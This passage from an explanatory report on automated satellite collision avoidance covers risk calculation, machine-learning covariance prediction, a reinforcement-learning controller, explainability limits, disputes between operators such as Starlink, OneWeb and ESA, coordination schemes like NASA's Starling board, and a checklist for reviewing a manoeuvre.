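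The proposed system computes collision risk with conventional formulas. The team tested four fast methods against an established reference method, using more than 1,000 conjunction data messages (CDMs) from ESA. One led to the same decision as the reference method in every case at the thresholds used, and should take about 5 milliseconds on the intended computer. The team left out machine-learning methods, partly because they may need more computing power and may not suit every case, but the software allows them to be added.

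When both satellites can move, the software also has to decide which one does. The negotiation method that Oliveira and colleagues build on compares factors such as fuel already used, remaining lifetime and the cost of the manoeuvre. Each operator gives every factor a weight between 0 and 1. Oliveira and colleagues plan to combine this method with fixed rules, because an on-board system has to reach a predictable answer quickly. A person can recalculate the outcome of such a negotiation only with both operators' weights, and a company might prefer not to reveal how much weight it gives to fuel.

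The reviewer may also need a record of the data each satellite had when it made a decision. *Semi-Decentralized Multi-Spacecraft Collision Avoidance under Communication Constraints* (2026) models two satellites with different operators over the last 24 hours before closest approach. The satellites decide every two hours, and also when a ground station is in view and they can synchronise their data. The ground reconciles the data but makes no decisions. In such a system, a choice that looks wrong on the combined data may have been reasonable given the data one satellite had at the time.

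### Models trained on past warnings

A conjunction produces a series of CDMs, and machine learning has its clearest use in helping the analyst predict how the series will end. *Space AI* (2025), a survey of the field, describes data-driven methods as most useful when they help sort alerts and reduce false urgency.

*AUTOCA Autonomous Collision Avoidance System* (Stroe, Stanculescu and colleagues, 2021) describes one example, the autoca software that GMV was developing with ESA and the satellite operator Eutelsat. A long short-term memory network takes the CDMs received so far and predicts how uncertain the other object's position will be at a later time. The software does the rest by ordinary calculation. It lays a grid over the encounter plane, treats each point as a possible future miss, and weights the points by how likely they are under the present covariance. It then computes the collision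 probability at each point with the predicted covariance. The total weight of the points where that probability exceeds the manoeuvre threshold is the chance that a later warning will require a manoeuvre.

If that chance is small, the operator can wait. To find the latest time for a decision, autoca starts from the last workable burn before the encounter and subtracts the time needed to upload the commands, prepare the command files, check for new conjunctions and hold a meeting of the responsible experts. The operator makes the final decision, and the software only gives a recommendation.

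Stroe and colleagues had 2,095,280 CDMs about 151,106 conjunctions in low Earth orbit, but only about 40% of the messages contained meaningful new information about the other object, and a fifth of the conjunctions had a single update. They trained on 80% of the data and kept the rest for validation and testing. They compared a plain network with one that has an attention mechanism, which lets it draw on every earlier message in the series. The score is 1 minus the median relative error, averaged over the three components of position, so a perfect prediction scores 1.

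| Covariance predicted for | Plain network | With attention |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours after the last update | 0.826 | 0.828 |
| 48 hours after the last update | 0.805 | 0.806 |
| 72 hours before closest approach | 0.852 | 0.861 |
| Time of closest approach | 0.513 | 0.702 |

The last row matters most for the decision, and a score of 0.702 there means a typical error of about 30%. If the combined variance in the earlier 50 m example were too low by that much, the calculated collision probability would fall from 7 in a million to about 3 in 10 million, and if it were too high by that much, the probability would rise to about 3 in 100,000. Roughly half of the predictions had larger errors. Stroe and colleagues chose the median to reduce the influence of outliers, which makes sense for comparing networks, but in collision avoidance a prediction with an unusually large error may be for a satellite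 that gets hit.

The study did not report how well autoca's recommendations worked, or compare the networks with a simple forecast, such as assuming that the covariance will stay the same or shrink at its usual rate. It is therefore evidence that a network can predict covariances somewhat usefully, but not yet that it makes good decisions.

The design makes inspection easier, though, because the network predicts one physical quantity, which an analyst can check against later CDMs. The analyst can also replace a doubtful value and rerun every later step.

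A model that answers "go" or "no-go" directly gives no intermediate result for a person to inspect. Ravi and colleagues trained a network of this kind on simulated conjunctions. DLR calls automating the process essential, but a go/no-go answer is difficult to check even in hindsight. If the satellite moves and no collision occurs, the record looks the same whether or not the manoeuvre was necessary. A model trained on analysts' past decisions also learns the analysts' habits and the ways their shift rota limited what they did.

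ESA tried to draw in outside researchers with a competition. In 2019 Francesca Letizia of its Space Debris Office announced that participants would get historical conjunction data from ESA missions. Luna, Ortiz Couder and Vargas-Acosta (2026), in *Satellite Trajectory Optimization via Proximal Policy Optimization for Space Debris Avoidance*, describe the task as predicting whether early alerts would grow into serious threats. They count ESA's anonymised dataset as one of the rare exceptions in a field where operators treat manoeuvre data as proprietary. Kessler, an open-source library, also forecasts how a series of conjunction data messages (CDMs) will develop. The natural baseline for any such model is to assume that the latest collision probability will not change.

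All of these models have few dangerous events to learn from. According to ESA's 2019 figures, a satellite had about 100 alerts a year that needed an analyst and made about one manoeuvre. A program that always output "no-go" would have been right about 99% of the time. Accuracy is therefore a useless measure here, so researchers use scores that count missed threats and false alarms separately.

Ravi and colleagues' simulated data included as many collisions as safe passes, so their network's F1-score of 88% would not carry over to real traffic, where collisions are much rarer. Suppose the network caught 88% of the dangerous cases and wrongly flagged 12% of the harmless ones, which would give that score on the simulated data. If only one alert in 100 were dangerous, about 7% of its "go" answers would be right. If one in 10,000 were, fewer than one in 1,000 would be. An operator as cautious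 as SpaceX might accept many false alarms, but a simple threshold also produces many, so the network may not be an improvement.

Testing for missed threats is also hard. To show with 95% confidence that a model misses fewer than 1% of dangerous events, a tester must run it on about 300 such events without a single miss. At one manoeuvre per satellite per year, collecting that many events takes 300 satellite-years of records, all from after the training period. Simulation can supply as many events as needed, but a model trained on them learns the simulator's errors along with its physics.

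Pooling data from several operators would help, but precise ephemerides, manoeuvre histories and internal uncertainty models are often proprietary. *Space AI* therefore discusses federated learning, in which each operator trains a shared model on its own data without handing that data over. However, this means no participant can inspect all the examples the model was trained on.

### A controller trained by trial and error

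In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions in a simulator, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to earn more. Luna and colleagues used it to train a controller for a satellite in geostationary orbit. Every second, the controller receives the satellite's position, velocity and remaining fuel, along with the positions of up to 100 pieces of debris, and outputs a thrust in three dimensions. The simulator accounts for the gravity of the Earth, Moon and Sun and for the mass the satellite loses as it burns fuel.

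The reward rises with survival, distance from the debris and the projected miss distance. It falls with fuel use and jerky thrusting, and a collision brings a large penalty. Training took a million steps in three stages of increasing difficulty. The algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, limits how far each update can change the controller's behaviour, which keeps one lucky run from undoing what it has learned.

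Luna and colleagues then ran 1,000 test encounters with this controller and four alternatives. One alternative was another learning method, a deep Q-network, which could choose only among seven fixed thrusts.

| Controller | Runs without a collision | Mean change in speed | Mean fuel used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proximal policy optimisation | 97.5% | 888 m/s | 254 kg |
| Deep Q-network | 38.0% | 148 m/s | 46 kg |
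| Planner with constant sideways thrust | 27.5% | 12 m/s | 4 kg |
| Rule based on distance and time | 20.7% | 438 m/s | 138 kg |
| No action | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The result has little bearing on present practice because the controllers had only about a minute to act. Satellites that took no action collided after 64 seconds on average, whereas operators of geostationary satellites can predict potential collisions up to 10 to 14 days ahead, according to Stroe and colleagues. With a minute's warning, only a very large burn helps. The successful controller used 888 m per second, almost 90,000 times ESA's typical avoidance burn. No operator would accept that if a burn of a centimetre per second the day before would also avoid the collision.

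The baselines are also weak. The first version of the distance-and-time rule failed in every run, and Luna and colleagues had to rewrite it. They describe the final version's thrust as pointing towards the debris in one passage and away from it in another. They acknowledge that the comparison lacks modern guidance methods and plan to add them. The simulator also records a "collision" when debris enters a safety radius that includes a margin, even if the objects don't touch.

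The most serious gap is that the controller is given the exact position of every object and no covariance, whereas the real decision is difficult because positions are uncertain. Luna and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with the simplified thruster and the lack of any safety guarantee, and suggest combining learned controllers with rule-based safety logic.

The researchers keep better records than much of the field. They publish the framework, fix the random seeds and log every run, so another researcher can replay an encounter second by second and see each thrust. But nobody can read the reason for a thrust from the network, which has roughly 180,000 adjustable parameters, judging by the description of its layers.

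### What an explanation can show

Researchers have several methods for explaining a learned decision. An attribution method changes or removes inputs, records how the output responds, and estimates how much each input contributed. A counterfactual is the smallest change to the inputs that would have reversed the decision, such as an 80 m larger miss distance that would have turned a "go" into a "no-go". If the network has an attention mechanism like autoca's, an analyst can also see which earlier messages it weighted most heavily.

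Attribution methods are good at finding models that rely on the wrong input. Suppose analysts order extra tracking for conjunctions that worry them, which produces more messages. A model trained on their decisions might learn to recommend a maneuver when there are many messages. It would do well in tests but fail on a dangerous object that few sensors had seen. An engineer would notice the problem if the attributions kept assigning most of the weight to the number of messages.

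However, a decision can be wrong even when its explanation is accurate. In the diluted example with an uncertainty of 1,000 m, the large covariance correctly explains the low probability. A supervisor who read "low risk, mainly because of the covariance" would know how the number came about, but might not realise that the operator hardly knew where the debris was.

An explanation of one decision does not show how the model will behave in the next. A counterfactual applies to one conjunction, and in a complicated model the counterfactual for a slightly different conjunction may be quite different. The method may also test the model on combinations of inputs that never occur, for example by shrinking the covariance while leaving the last observation four days old. Two attribution methods can assign different importance to the same inputs for the same decision, and there is often no independent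 way to tell which is closer to what the model does. A large attention weight on a message shows that the network drew on it, but finding out whether the answer depended on that message requires removing it and running the network again.

Explanations of a controller's behaviour can also go beyond the evidence. Luna and colleagues attribute their controller's 25 collisions to "deliberate risk-taking near the boundary", but report no experiment that would distinguish this from error. They explain its heavy fuel use by a reward that put too much weight on avoiding collisions. That may be right, but the published training settings deduct 8 points for each metre per second and 1,000 for a collision. At those rates, using 888 m per second loses at least four times as many points as a collision, even with the reduced penalty that applies near debris. A collision also ends the run and forfeits later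 rewards, so the settings alone don't show whether the explanation is correct. The cause of the heavy fuel use is still uncertain, even though the code, the reward and the logs are all described in public.

Whether explanations help a supervisor catch a bad manoeuvre is a separate question, which takes experiments with people.

### Secret rules and opaque models

People who call an automated satellite a "black box" may mean that its decision rules are secret, or that they are hard to understand even when public. Starlink's miss-distance criteria are secret, but SpaceX's engineers can presumably look them up. Anyone can inspect Luna and colleagues' controller, but how it makes decisions is opaque even to the people who trained it.

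SpaceX could open its secret rule to inspection by publishing the distances it uses, or by showing them in confidence to other operators or a regulator. Anyone with those distances and the inputs could then check its decisions. SpaceX would also have to disclose how it discounts doubtful data, since the OneWeb case shows that the threshold alone does not determine the outcome. A company may have commercial reasons to keep such details secret, but those reasons are weaker for a few distances than for an entire design.

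Disclosure helps much less with an opaque model, because nobody can work out what the satellite will do by reading 180,000 published numbers. The owner has to test the model on real conjunctions that were not used to train it, including enough dangerous ones to make the results meaningful. The owner can also limit the model's output to a quantity that people can check later, as autoca does, and leave the go/no-go decision to a published rule. An independent calculation of each proposed burn would catch many bad manoeuvres, whatever system produced them, but it would miss a wrong "no-go" unless somebody ran it on those cases too.

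Starlink's system may be both secret and opaque, since public documents do not rule out that it contains learned parts alongside its thresholds. An outside auditor could still test such a system by feeding it old warnings and comparing its answers with what the objects later did. This would show how often the system errs, which is useful to a regulator, but an operator whose satellite is in the way tonight needs to know the path the system has planned.

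## Finding out what the other satellite will do

Suppose two satellites at 550 km are due at the same crossing point at the same moment. If one arrives 0.2 seconds late, it is about 1.5 km short of the point when the other passes through, and if the orbits cross at a right angle, the two never come closer than about 1.1 km. Changing the satellite's speed by roughly 6 mm per second a day earlier is enough to cause that delay. But if both operators choose that burn, both satellites arrive 0.2 seconds late and still collide.

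Both operators might also wait, each expecting the other to move. And a routine burn can make a safe pass dangerous. Suppose one satellite is due at the crossing point 0.2 seconds before the other, so neither has to move. If the operator of the leading satellite then makes a small orbit correction that delays it by 0.2 seconds, the two will arrive together. A rule about who moves would keep the operators from both maneuvering or both waiting. To account for routine burns as well, each operator has to know the other satellite's planned path.

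In 2023, Hejduk, Miller and colleagues from NASA, SpaceX and two other organisations reported in *Conjunction Assessment and Deconfliction Paradigm for Co-located Satellite Constellations* that operators had no duty to register a contact person, no standard risk level at which to respond, and no standard way for their computers to exchange plans. They say a scenario very similar to the double burn led to the collision of Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251. The comparison is loose, since Cosmos 2251 was no longer working and could not have manoeuvred.

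### Aeolus, September 2019

On 2 September 2019, ESA moved its Earth-observation satellite Aeolus out of the way of a Starlink satellite. SpaceX was testing the Starlink satellite's thrusters by lowering its orbit, which had reached about 310 km, where Aeolus operated. ESA had never had to move Aeolus to avoid anything before.

Several days earlier, the collision probability was 1 in 50,000, and SpaceX decided not to move. The probability then rose to 1 in 1,000, ten times the usual threshold. One news report, citing unnamed sources, claimed that SpaceX "refused" to move. SpaceX told The Space Review that a bug in its on-call paging system kept the Starlink operator from seeing the messages about the increase, and that it would otherwise have worked out with ESA which satellite should move.

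The satellite was not in autonomous mode. SpaceX's David Goldstein said that month that the company used the mode only in operational orbits and had disabled it on this satellite. The NZ Herald, in an article from the Telegraph, later wrote that SpaceX switched the system off after the close approach, but Goldstein's account is more direct, and he gave it within weeks of the event. According to him, the failure was in communication between people.

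Both sides concluded that email would soon be inadequate. Holger Krag, who led ESA's space safety work, said that without traffic rules and communication protocols, everything depended on the operators' pragmatism. Goldstein agreed that individual emails could not cope with the growing traffic. Under the threshold of 1 in 100,000 that SpaceX reported in 2021, a Starlink satellite in autonomous mode would have moved at the first estimate, days before the missed messages. Unless ESA had learned of that burn in time, it might have made one of its own.

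ESA's director of operations, Rolf Densing, still called the event a close call in April 2021 and said that coordination "did not work very well". According to SpaceNews, he told reporters that SpaceX had been very cooperative since then.

### OneWeb, spring 2021

OneWeb launched 36 satellites on 25 March 2021. One of them, OneWeb-0178, was due to pass close to Starlink-1546 as it climbed through an altitude of about 450 km. According to OneWeb, the US tracking squadron warned on 30 March that the two satellites would come within about 60 m of each other on 3 April. It put the chance of a collision at 1.3%, which is 130 times the customary threshold.

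OneWeb's account comes mostly from Chris McLaughlin, its head of government affairs. He told the Telegraph that OneWeb's engineers emailed SpaceX, got no reply at first, and then heard that they shouldn't worry. He said the engineers were not prepared to let the Starlink satellite act by itself, adding, "We had no idea how it worked." He gave two versions of what happened next. In one, SpaceX disabled the automated system so OneWeb could move safely. In the other, SpaceX said it could do nothing to avoid a collision, so it switched the system off.

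On 20 April, SpaceX gave the FCC its own chronology, which SpaceNews summarised. In a call on 2 April, SpaceX pointed out that LeoLabs, a company with its own tracking radars, put the collision probability well below 1 in 100,000. A comparison of the two operators' orbit data had briefly shown much higher values, including the 1.3%, but OneWeb acknowledged that it had underestimated the uncertainty in its predictions. Less than two hours later, OneWeb decided it could not wait for more data and asked SpaceX to turn off the automated system. SpaceX did so, and OneWeb moved its satellite the next day. SpaceX said the probability had become insignificant by then.

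The satellites passed 1,120 m apart according to the US squadron and 1,072 m apart according to LeoLabs. OneWeb had moved its satellite by then, so these distances don't prove that the warning was wrong. But the 1.3% figure seems to assume too little uncertainty. With a combined size of 12 m and equal uncertainty in both directions, the simplified formula gives 1.3% or more at a 60 m miss only if the uncertainty is between about 34 and 55 m. That would be a remarkably good prediction for a satellite that was still raising its orbit, which fits SpaceX's claim that OneWeb's covariance was too small.

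The companies also disagreed about their meeting with the FCC. SpaceX wrote that there had been no "close call" and that OneWeb had offered to retract its statements. OneWeb replied that it had made no such offer and stood by them, although it praised the exchange of data between the engineers. Both had commercial reasons to argue, because SpaceX was seeking permission to lower the planned orbits of 2,825 satellites and OneWeb opposed this. A week before the meeting, OneWeb had proposed that the FCC require SpaceX to coordinate closely with other operators and "not rely solely on its automated system".

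On either account, OneWeb had good reason to want the system off before moving its own satellite. If Starlink-1546 had reacted to an older prediction at the same time, the two burns could have cancelled each other out. Switching the system off made the Starlink satellite's path predictable, but presumably left it without automatic protection against other objects until SpaceX switched the system back on. McLaughlin said that SpaceX later offered to open up its algorithm to OneWeb. Other competitors had no such offer, and John Janka of the satellite operator Viasat complained that nobody knew anything about the mechanism.

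### The Chinese space station, 2021

In December 2021, China complained to the United Nations that its space station had to dodge Starlink satellites twice. The first, Starlink-1095, had descended from its usual orbit at about 555 km to about 382 km before the encounter on 1 July. The second, Starlink-2305, was still manoeuvring when it approached on 21 October. China wrote that it didn't know the satellite's manoeuvre strategy and could hardly assess the errors in its predicted orbit, so it moved the station to protect the astronauts.

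The United States answered in January 2022 that its Space Command had not estimated a significant probability of collision in either case. It said the encounters had not met its emergency criteria, so it had sent no warning. It also said it knew of no attempt by China to contact it before the complaint. China's foreign ministry said its authorities had emailed the American side several times after the incidents and received no reply. The Space Review could not establish which account was true. Both could be true if the emails went to an address that nobody monitored.

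The two governments' technical claims also conflict less than they seem to. A low calculated probability of collision does little to reassure an operator if the other satellite keeps thrusting and the operator doesn't have its burn schedule. The United States did not publish its estimates, and China did not publish the distances it had expected.

The best independent evidence comes from the astronomer Jonathan McDowell, who reconstructed both encounters from public orbit data. He found that each Starlink satellite would probably have passed within a kilometre or so of the station if the station had not manoeuvred. In July the station burned at about 09:50 UTC, less than four hours before the expected encounter. The Starlink satellite appears to have made a small avoidance burn at around the same time, apparently without any contact between the operators. This closely resembles the double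 burn in the opening example. In October the station moved nearly 19 hours before the expected encounter, and Starlink-2305 does not appear to have made any avoidance burn. Nobody else had confirmed the distances when The Space Review discussed them, and public orbit data are unreliable for satellites under continuous electric thrust.

SpaceX's Bill Gerstenmaier said in November 2021 that the company checked for close approaches to the Chinese space station and passed the information to the US State Department, but that he didn't know what happened after that. According to de Selding, the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs has also acted as a go-between in several close approaches because one of the operators would not deal directly with a private company.

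### Missing notice in 2025

In its report to the FCC at the end of 2025, SpaceX also complained that a spacecraft of the Japanese company Astroscale had made an unannounced manoeuvre. Astroscale rejected this, saying it had communicated the manoeuvre beforehand and followed the Japanese guidelines for orbital operations, according to TechRider (2026), a Romanian site relaying a report by New Scientist.

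That second-hand account gives no times or distances, so readers cannot tell who was right. Both companies could be right if Astroscale gave notice through a channel SpaceX did not use, or too late for the next screening. A dated ephemeris that included the burn would settle much of the dispute, because anyone could check when Astroscale shared the plan and whether the spacecraft followed it.

In December 2025, a similar quarrel arose over a satellite that, as far as anyone reported, had never manoeuvred. A Chinese Kinetica 1 rocket had released nine satellites, one of which later passed within 200 m of Starlink-6079 at an altitude of 560 km. Michael Nicolls, SpaceX's vice president of Starlink engineering, wrote that as far as SpaceX knew, nobody had coordinated the launch with existing satellites. In *Spacecraft from Chinese launch nearly slammed into Starlink satellite, SpaceX says*, Wall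 (2025) also quotes the launch company, CAS Space, which replied that it had chosen the launch window to avoid known objects, as its rules required, and that the close pass came nearly 48 hours after the satellites' release, long after the launch mission had ended.

McDowell agreed in Jonathan's Space Report (2026) that the pass fell in the gap after launch screening. US tracking data had not arrived in time for SpaceX to make an avoidance burn, even though the Space Force catalogued this launch unusually quickly. McDowell thought the other object might be an Emirati satellite, but wasn't sure. Starlink's automation could not help because it had no usable data on the other satellite. Only the new satellites' owners, who included organisations in China, the United Arab Emirates, Egypt and Nepal, could have supplied the missing information.

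### Publishing the planned path

The obvious remedy is for every operator to publish an ephemeris that includes its planned burns. Operators can start doing this before their satellites appear in the official catalogue. SpaceX arranges temporary catalogue numbers for its satellites before launch and uploads their ephemerides as soon as it can after deployment, usually within several hours. It also releases the satellites at an average altitude of about 300 km, where there are few working spacecraft. Owners who share a rocket to 560 km cannot choose such an empty orbit, but they can arrange temporary numbers and upload ephemerides.

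For an automated fleet, the harder problem is keeping the published path up to date. Hejduk and colleagues report that in 2023, each Starlink satellite recalculated its position about every ten minutes and predicted its path for the next 48 hours. If the satellite was going to drift out of its small assigned box, the software planned a correction, which often happened daily. The software then checked the planned path against the conjunction data messages (CDMs) that SpaceX had uploaded.

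The US squadron deliberately prepared those messages with a large search volume around each satellite's path, so they covered objects that would come near only if the satellite changed course. The software could therefore test alternative burns without asking for another screening. Ordinary corrections could change until 12 hours before they took effect, or until 3 hours before for satellites on their way up or down. After that, only the collision-avoidance software could alter the plan. The satellite sent any new plan to the ground at the next reasonable opportunity, and typically carried it out within about five hours of finishing the plan, or within about an hour during a climb or descent.

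The official screening, which runs every eight hours, is much slower. *Automating Maneuvers* (Newman and Hejduk, 2024) recommends that operators allow 16 hours for a plan to pass through it, in case the file misses one run and has to wait for the next. A Starlink satellite can plan and complete a burn in less than a third of that time. Other operators can screen against SpaceX's hourly ephemerides themselves, but even an hourly file can miss a burn that a climbing satellite plans and makes between updates.

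The delay does little harm when the other object is debris, because debris does not maneuver. It is manageable with a traditionally run satellite if that satellite keeps to its published path. But when two automated fleets meet, information about each fleet's planned burns may reach the other too late. Hejduk and colleagues call this situation "simply not resolvable" under the existing arrangements. Making one fleet responsible for all avoidance burns would not solve the problem, because the other might make a routine correction at the same time.

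They also argue that the important factor is how quickly the operator can share its data and decisions with others, and that whether the software runs on the satellite or on the ground matters less than people think. On this view, an on-board system with a constant radio link can be easier for other operators to coordinate with than a ground system whose operator uploads a file twice a week.

Publishing a file also helps only if the people who need it get it and trust it. By 2023 at the latest, SpaceX's uploads to Space-Track.org included the burns that raise and lower its satellites. If they already did in October 2021, the plan for Starlink-2305 was in a file that the Chinese station's controllers either did not see or would not rely on. In February 2022, China began publishing the station's orbit daily in the compact standard format that most public catalogues use. That format gives the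 current orbit but no planned burns.

### Agreeing on who moves

SpaceX signed an agreement with NASA in January 2021, a few months before the OneWeb dispute, and NASA published it in March. The Space Generation Advisory Council's *Flight safety coordination with NASA assets* suggests that the agreement could be the first between a company and a national space agency to set traffic rules for low Earth orbit. Its main rule is that the Starlink satellite moves and the NASA spacecraft stays on its planned path, unless SpaceX tells NASA otherwise.

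The *Nonreimbursable Space Act Agreement* (2021) between NASA and SpaceX attaches conditions to NASA's commitment not to manoeuvre. If a NASA mission needs an unscreened burn within 24 hours, NASA contacts SpaceX, provides new CDMs and gives at least 8 hours' notice of an emergency change. SpaceX uploads those CDMs to its satellites on request. It supplies its own ephemerides at least three times a day, marks satellites that can no longer manoeuvre, and tells NASA about process changes that affect NASA. In their working orbits, Starlink satellites are to stay out of a box that extends 2 km above and below the International Space Station and 25 km from it in each horizontal direction.

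No similar arrangement covered the Chinese station in 2021. If McDowell's estimates are right, both Starlink satellites came well inside a box of that size, although neither was in its working orbit at the time.

The agreement commits both parties only to "reasonable efforts" and creates no legal claims beyond those in existing law. NASA accepts that its own spacecraft might have to move if a Starlink satellite's thruster has failed. SpaceX's listed duties do not include explaining why a satellite did or did not manoeuvre. Hejduk and colleagues, who include engineers from both parties, say the arrangement has proven effective. They also acknowledge that it makes one side solely responsible for moving and restricts the other side's freedom to change course, and they doubt that it would work with several large automated fleets.

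For satellites that have to pass through Starlink's orbits, SpaceX usually arranges what it calls "time-domain deconfliction". The passing satellite is responsible for avoiding the conjunction while it is still far off, and the Starlink satellite takes over closer to the time. SpaceX says this gives each pair two chances to avoid a collision, and that the operators don't need to talk every time one of them acts.

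In the opening example, the passing satellite might burn two days ahead to arrive 0.2 seconds late. If its thruster is too weak and it will be only 0.05 seconds late, the Starlink satellite can make up the difference by arriving 0.15 seconds early. It has to be early, because a delay would undo the effect of the first burn. The method therefore depends on SpaceX having the other satellite's new path before its own turn, and on the other operator not changing that path after the handover. SpaceX's report does not give the time of the handover, which the two operators presumably agree on in advance.

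Nearly all operators without such an agreement let SpaceX do the maneuvering. In the half-year to May 2026, other satellites moved for Starlink fewer than 20 times. When SpaceX can't reach another operator in a high-risk case, it moves its own satellite. An operator with no agreement therefore has a fairly good idea of who will move, but not when or in which direction.

### The Starling test

NASA had to deal with the problem of two automated fleets sooner than it expected. Its Starling mission consists of four small satellites that plan and carry out their own manoeuvres. NASA originally planned to fly them at 555 km, in the middle of the Starlink fleet. Its collision analysts advised flying 10 km higher, according to SpaceNews, but the two fleets were still close enough to have conjunctions. NASA and SpaceX decided to use the two fleets for an experiment called Starling 1.5.

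The 2023 plan that Hejduk and colleagues describe replaces the screening every eight hours with a computer on the ground that holds the current planned path of every participating satellite. Whenever an operator submits a new ephemeris, the computer compares it with all the others and returns the results within a minute. The operator labels each submission in one of three ways. A "candidate" path is only an idea, and nobody else sees the results. A "candidate-definitive" path becomes the satellite's official plan if the screening finds no conjunction above the operator's risk limit. A "definitive" path becomes the official plan whatever the screening finds.

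The team at first wanted everyone to use the conditional option, so that the list of official plans would never contain a dangerous conjunction. They gave this up partly because satellites that can't manoeuvre and changes in the upper atmosphere would create dangerous conjunctions anyway. Whichever operator submitted the next update would then have to resolve each conflict, which would penalise frequent updates and let operators push work onto others by updating rarely. A central computer could instead use a set of rules to assign each manoeuvre, but operators would have to reveal private details of their fleets and accept its decisions. The team thought this was politically unrealistic across countries.

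They settled on a shared board that lists every high-risk conjunction, at first with no one responsible for it. Either operator can then claim the conjunction, which means that operator will soon submit a new path that avoids the collision without creating another dangerous conjunction. The other operator should then keep its satellite on its current path. An operator can also refuse, perhaps because its satellite has no working thruster, the warning came too late, or the risk is below its own threshold. The entry stays visible until the satellites have passed, and it reopens if the risk rises again. The board lets the operators decide who should move by any method they like, whereas the weighted negotiation planned in ESA's CREAM programme would calculate this for them.

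The board cannot force anyone to move. If one operator refuses or does not respond, the other can see this, move its own satellite and complain later. The team expected licensing agencies to audit the record of claims and refusals and to act against operators that broke the terms of their licences.

To limit the experiment's risk, the team planned to lower the action threshold artificially, so that harmless conjunctions would trigger the whole procedure, and to handle any serious conjunction by hand. People would be on the loop, watching throughout and able to stop the automated process with kill switches.

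NASA later reported that Starling had used a screening service built by SpaceX to accept responsibility for a close approach with a Starlink satellite. Starling then planned and carried out the manoeuvre by itself, which resolved the close approach, according to project manager Nathan Benz. Normally, the two operators would have coordinated by phone or email, and the manoeuvre could have taken several days to plan and carry out. SpaceX has since offered fast screening to other operators alongside its Stargaze tracking service.

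This is good evidence that the chain can work from start to finish between two automated fleets. But NASA does not give the number of manoeuvres, the distances, or how often anyone used a kill switch. In the case it describes, one side volunteered and the other let it. NASA reports no results for the harder cases, in which both operators refuse, a connection fails after one of them has claimed, or the claimant's burn goes wrong with an hour left.

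### What another operator can verify

Some of these remedies only settle who is responsible, while others give an outsider something to check.

| Remedy | Who moves | What another operator can check before the burn |
|---|---|---|
| Published ephemerides | Not settled | The planned path, if the file is up to date |
| NASA–SpaceX agreement | The Starlink satellite | Only the ephemerides exchanged under it |
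| Time-domain deconfliction | The passing satellite early on, the Starlink satellite later | Nothing, unless the operators also exchange ephemerides |
| Starling's shared board | Whoever claims the conjunction | The claim at once, and the new path once the claimant submits it |

Even when an agreement assigns responsibility for avoiding a collision, a controller can be unsure what the other satellite will do. For example, a NASA controller might see a close approach in the latest warning but no avoidance burn in the Starlink ephemeris. The burn may come later, SpaceX's own data may put the risk below its threshold, or the satellite may have failed. The agreement doesn't help the controller tell which of these is true, and because NASA has promised 8 hours' notice of any emergency change, the controller can't wait indefinitely to find out. The practical solution is to call SpaceX, although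 automation was supposed to replace such calls.

The controller can compare the new ephemeris with their own satellite's path, recalculate the miss distance and collision probability, and see whether the burn would work. If the covariance in the ephemeris file looks too small, they can repeat the calculation with a larger one.

The file still comes from the operator whose system the controller wants to check, so it is only evidence of what that operator intends. To check where the satellite is, the controller needs tracking from somebody else, as SpaceX did when it used LeoLabs to question the 1.3% estimate. Independent tracking can test a plan's starting point beforehand, but it can confirm the burn only after the satellite has made it. If the burn is an hour or two before the encounter, the confirmation may come too late to be useful.

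In 2021, OneWeb was about to move its own satellite and needed to know how Starlink-1546 would react. Even a perfect ephemeris would not have told it, because a published path gives a satellite's plan for the current situation, and SpaceX's plan might change as soon as OneWeb's did. Submitting a candidate path to a service like Starling's would show OneWeb which conjunctions its manoeuvre would cause, but not how the Starlink satellite would respond. To predict that, OneWeb would need to know SpaceX's rules, including the unpublished miss distances. Alternatively, OneWeb could claim the conjunction and have SpaceX hold Starlink-1546 to its path for that encounter, leaving it free to avoid other objects.

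## Checking a proposed manoeuvre before it is carried out

Even after receiving the other operator's plan, an operator must decide whether its own proposed burn is right. NASA leaves that decision, and the burn itself, to each satellite's owner or operator. The operator can check the plan in the order shown in the table below. If a step fails, the operator should correct the plan before continuing, because the later steps would otherwise test a plan that is about to change.

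| Step | Evidence | What a fault can look like |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fresh data | The latest warning and the time of the last observations | The plan is older than the newest tracking |
| 2. Collision probability | A second calculation with other software or other tracking | The two results differ by a factor of ten |
| 3. Effect of the burn | The new miss distance, worked out separately | The burn brings the satellites closer together |
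| 4. New conjunctions | A screening of the path after the burn | The screening used the old path |
| 5. The other operator's plan | Its latest ephemeris, or its word on who will move | Both satellites are due to burn |
| 6. Cost | Speed change, remaining fuel, lost service | The burn is several times larger than necessary |
| 7. Commands | The command file that will go to the satellite | The file differs from the plan that passed screening |
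| 8. Confirmation | Tracking after the burn | The satellite is still on its old path |

The earlier example can serve as a test case. The predicted miss is 200 m, the uncertainty 100 m and the combined size 10 m, so the collision probability is about 7 in 10,000. The two orbits cross at a right angle, each takes 95 minutes, and the operator's satellite is due at the crossing point just after the other one. The system proposes speeding the satellite up by 2.2 mm per second, eight orbits before closest approach, to reduce the probability to 1 in a million.

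### Fresh data and a second probability

NASA's analysts typically get conjunction data messages (CDMs) three times a day, starting about a week before closest approach. But Mashiku, Newman and Highsmith (2025) report in *NASA Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis (CARA) Compendium for Artificial Intelligence* that most high-risk conjunctions have fewer than seven messages. Close approaches within 5 km often have fewer than four. A reviewer therefore has to judge the trend from a few messages, and one more can change the assessment.

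Solar storms are a common reason for a sudden change because they make the upper atmosphere expand, so satellites meet more drag than forecast. Mashiku and colleagues describe three satellites during one such period. For one, new tracking cleared a conjunction on day 4, but a conjunction with the same object reappeared on day 6. Another satellite's conjunction disappeared on day 3 and came back after the storm with one day left. The third satellite had made a routine burn on day 3, and the storm then caused a high-risk conjunction with only hours of warning. In all three cases, an approval given before the storm would have been of little use.

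Old data can also make a burn ineffective when one is still needed. Suppose a storm or an unannounced manoeuvre changes the prediction from a miss of 200 m on one side to a miss of 100 m on the other. The proposed burn adds 213 m in the original direction, so it would result in a miss of 113 m on the original side and use fuel to gain only 13 m. The reviewer should compare the time of the plan with the time of the newest message, and do so again just before the commands are sent.

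A second calculation can catch only errors in the parts it does not share with the first. Running the same program again on the same message only shows that the program gives the same answer twice. Different software can reveal a programming error or a confusion of units, but it will reproduce any mistake in the message. Finding a mistake in the predicted positions requires other tracking data, from the operator's own navigation receiver or from a company with its own sensors. The ISO standard *Space systems* (2026) calls for the parties to exchange physical, operational and manoeuvrability data, partly so that each can assess the risk independently.

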